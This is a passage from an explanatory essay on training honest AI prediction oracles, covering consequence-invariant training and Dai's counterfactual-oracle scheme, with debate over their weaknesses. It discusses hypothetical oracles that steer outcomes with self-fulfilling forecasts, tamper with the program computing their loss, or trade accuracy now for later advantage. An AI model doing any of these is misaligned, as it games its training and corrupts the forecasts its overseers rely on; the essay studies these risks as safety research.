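*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a set of rules called consequence-invariant training. The predictor learns from a fixed dataset, and the training objective is lowest when its answers match the Bayesian posterior, which is what someone with given starting beliefs should conclude from that dataset. Developers may penalise the predictor for departing from the posterior, but not for what its answers cause.

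The rules forbid any training signal that rewards, penalises, ranks or selects a predictor based on the actual or predicted consequences of releasing its answers. This excludes reinforcement learning on later outcomes. It also excludes the retailer's year-long trial, because developers may choose between saved versions of a model only by measures calculated from the fixed dataset, not by the errors each version makes after deployment.

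The predictor can still learn to answer questions about consequences, including those of its own answers. For example, developers may ask it how likely the shop is to succeed if the system announces a 90% chance. The predictor treats the announced figure as set from outside, and no training signal passes back through it. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small, artificial situations in which predictions influence outcomes and adding the results to the dataset, so the predictor can learn how such influence works.

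They also state the rule formally. If two possible futures have the same past and are equally likely under the starting beliefs, swapping them throughout should not change how training proceeds. Training that favours a predictor for bringing about the first future over the second breaks the rule.

Their example is a number that moves up or down by one at each step, where any forecast between 25% and 75% for an upward move comes true. Ordinary squared error would favour a forecast of 25% or 75%, which has a loss of 0.1875, over a forecast of 50%, which has a loss of 0.25. A predictor that satisfies the rule must treat the two directions as mirror images, so it must give an upward move at 5 the same probability as a downward move at −5. It therefore can't steer the number towards 10 from both sides. But it could steer the number towards 0, which is its own mirror image, so the rule doesn't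 exclude all steering. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that it is also hard to tell from a system's behaviour whether its training followed the rule.

Later outcomes can be used in training only as ordinary observations in a larger dataset for a new run. For example, the retailer could record that it opened a shop in March and made a loss, and train the next predictor on this record along with everything else. The current predictor gains nothing by influencing the next one's records, because the dataset it was trained on doesn't change.

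The new records would still be selectively labelled, although this is an inference from the rules. Suppose the first predictor gives a certain kind of shop a 30% chance of profit when the true chance is 60%, so the retailer opens none of them. The larger dataset then contains no results for these shops, and the next predictor has no direct evidence of the mistake. The first predictor's answers caused this gap even though it had no incentive to cause it.

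Opening some of these shops at random would provide the missing outcomes, as random loans do for a lender. If managers instead use knowledge that isn't in the file to choose 100 of 1,000 such shops, perhaps 80 will succeed. A predictor that ignores how the managers chose will then predict an 80% success rate for the other 900.

Bengio and colleagues' framework can represent this in principle. Their dataset includes both the statements and variables for which statements someone recorded, so the posterior can take into account that managers chose these 100 shops and passed over the other 900. How much this helps depends on what the predictor can learn about the managers' reasons. The argument for accuracy also requires that the data eventually reveal everything about the world's causal structure that observable facts could reveal. The result of a shop that had no chance of opening isn't an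 observable fact in this sense, unless other observations imply it. If they don't, the predictor can at best report its uncertainty honestly.

There may still be more than one accurate answer, as with the startup. Bengio and colleagues use separate code around the predictor to choose between them. That code has to follow written criteria that people can audit, such as preferring the answer with the lower predicted chance of harm. Heitzig offers his set of probabilities as an alternative that requires less judgement.

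The rules also don't cover what customers do. If several companies sell oracles and buyers keep the ones that seem most accurate about the actions the buyers took, the market will select oracles by later results even if every company follows the rules in training. Hudson lists economic competition among the pressures that could produce manipulative forecasts.

### Labelling a random subset after the answer

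Another approach lets the oracle keep learning from new questions but prevents anyone from reading the answers it learns from. Wei Dai explains it in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, a post that draws on proposals by Stuart Armstrong and Paul Christiano.

1. The oracle answers a question, and a protected system stores the answer where nobody can see it.
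2. A random draw that the oracle can't predict decides whether the question is for training or for use.
3. If it is for training, people or other systems produce the correct label without seeing the answer. A simple program measures the distance between the two, and the oracle learns from the result.
4. If it is for use, people read the answer and act on it, and the oracle learns nothing.

Suppose the draw selects 5% of questions for training, and all of those have labels. For the shop with a 60% chance, the expected loss is 0.05 × 0.240 = 0.0120 if the oracle reports 60%, and 0.05 × 0.252 = 0.0126 if it reports 49%. The honest report has the lower expected loss without any weights, because the answer doesn't affect whether it is scored. The answer also can't change the outcome, since nobody has read it. Because the oracle can't tell the two kinds of question apart when it answers, its accuracy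 on training questions is a fair guide to its accuracy on the others at the time it answers them.

The method works best when someone can produce the label without acting, for example by spending a week working out the answer. The retailer can label a shop only by opening it. Managers decide the training questions without the oracle, so only the shops they choose to open get labels. If the retailer asks 10,000 questions, uses 500 for training, and managers open 30% of those shops, the oracle gets 150 labels and none for shops that managers would never open. The draw stops the oracle from influencing which labels exist, but the labels are still selective because managers decide which shops to open. The retailer could open some of the 500 shops at random, but it would then pay for bad shops again.

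A second difficulty is that the oracle learns what happens when nobody reads its answer. In a worked version of Heitzig's startup example, the company has a 40% chance of success if the oracle says nothing, but announcing 40% lowers the chance to about 31%. Heitzig argues that a forecast which assumes nobody will read it describes a different world from the one its reader is in. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that an AI could predict what would happen in an imagined world where it doesn't exist or has no effect. The same objection applies to their suggestion. Such forecasts are most useful where people's reactions to them matter little.

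Dai originally claimed that an oracle trained this way couldn't cheat, as long as the program that computed the loss was secure. Alex Turner objected in a comment that the program is a physical system in the same world as the oracle, so a capable oracle might find a way to tamper with it. Dai replied that storing the answer with minimal processing and using a simple measure of distance should make this much less likely. Another commenter added that gradient descent wouldn't train an oracle to tamper.

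Dai then saw a deeper problem and added a note to the post saying he had changed his mind. An oracle that tries to match the label and one that tries to lower the computed loss behave identically as long as neither has a chance to cheat, so training can't distinguish them. Even the first might try to change the label to match its answer. He concluded that developers need an oracle that tries to match the label but treats the label as something it can't influence, even if it can. He thought this was a rather unnatural kind of system for training to produce.

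Others discussed whether the oracle might sacrifice accuracy on one question to do better on later ones. One commenter imagined an algorithm that leaves a model alone after each success and replaces it with a random one after each failure. After a very long time, the surviving model is likely to be one whose behaviour leads to success on every later question, including by making those questions easier. He first applied this argument to common training methods, but later withdrew it for gradient descent and kept it for evolutionary algorithms. His revised view fits Krueger and colleagues' results. Dai also argued that gradient descent would reduce any tendency to plan ahead, because planning ahead lowers accuracy on the current question. Another participant was less sure, since training might find a model that optimises for success on later questions just because such models are easier to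 find.

The random draw can also fail when several companies use it. Suppose two companies each train an oracle to forecast the same share price, and each makes its own random draw. On a day when the first company hides its oracle's answer, the second may publish its own. If the second oracle forecasts a crash and traders believe it and sell, the price falls, and the first oracle learns that predicting a crash was right. On other days the roles are reversed. Each oracle then learns from prices moved by the other's published forecasts, and a forecast that both have learned to make can come true for as long as traders believe it. The commenter who raised this problem suggested that the companies would have to share one random draw, so that both hide their answers on the same days.
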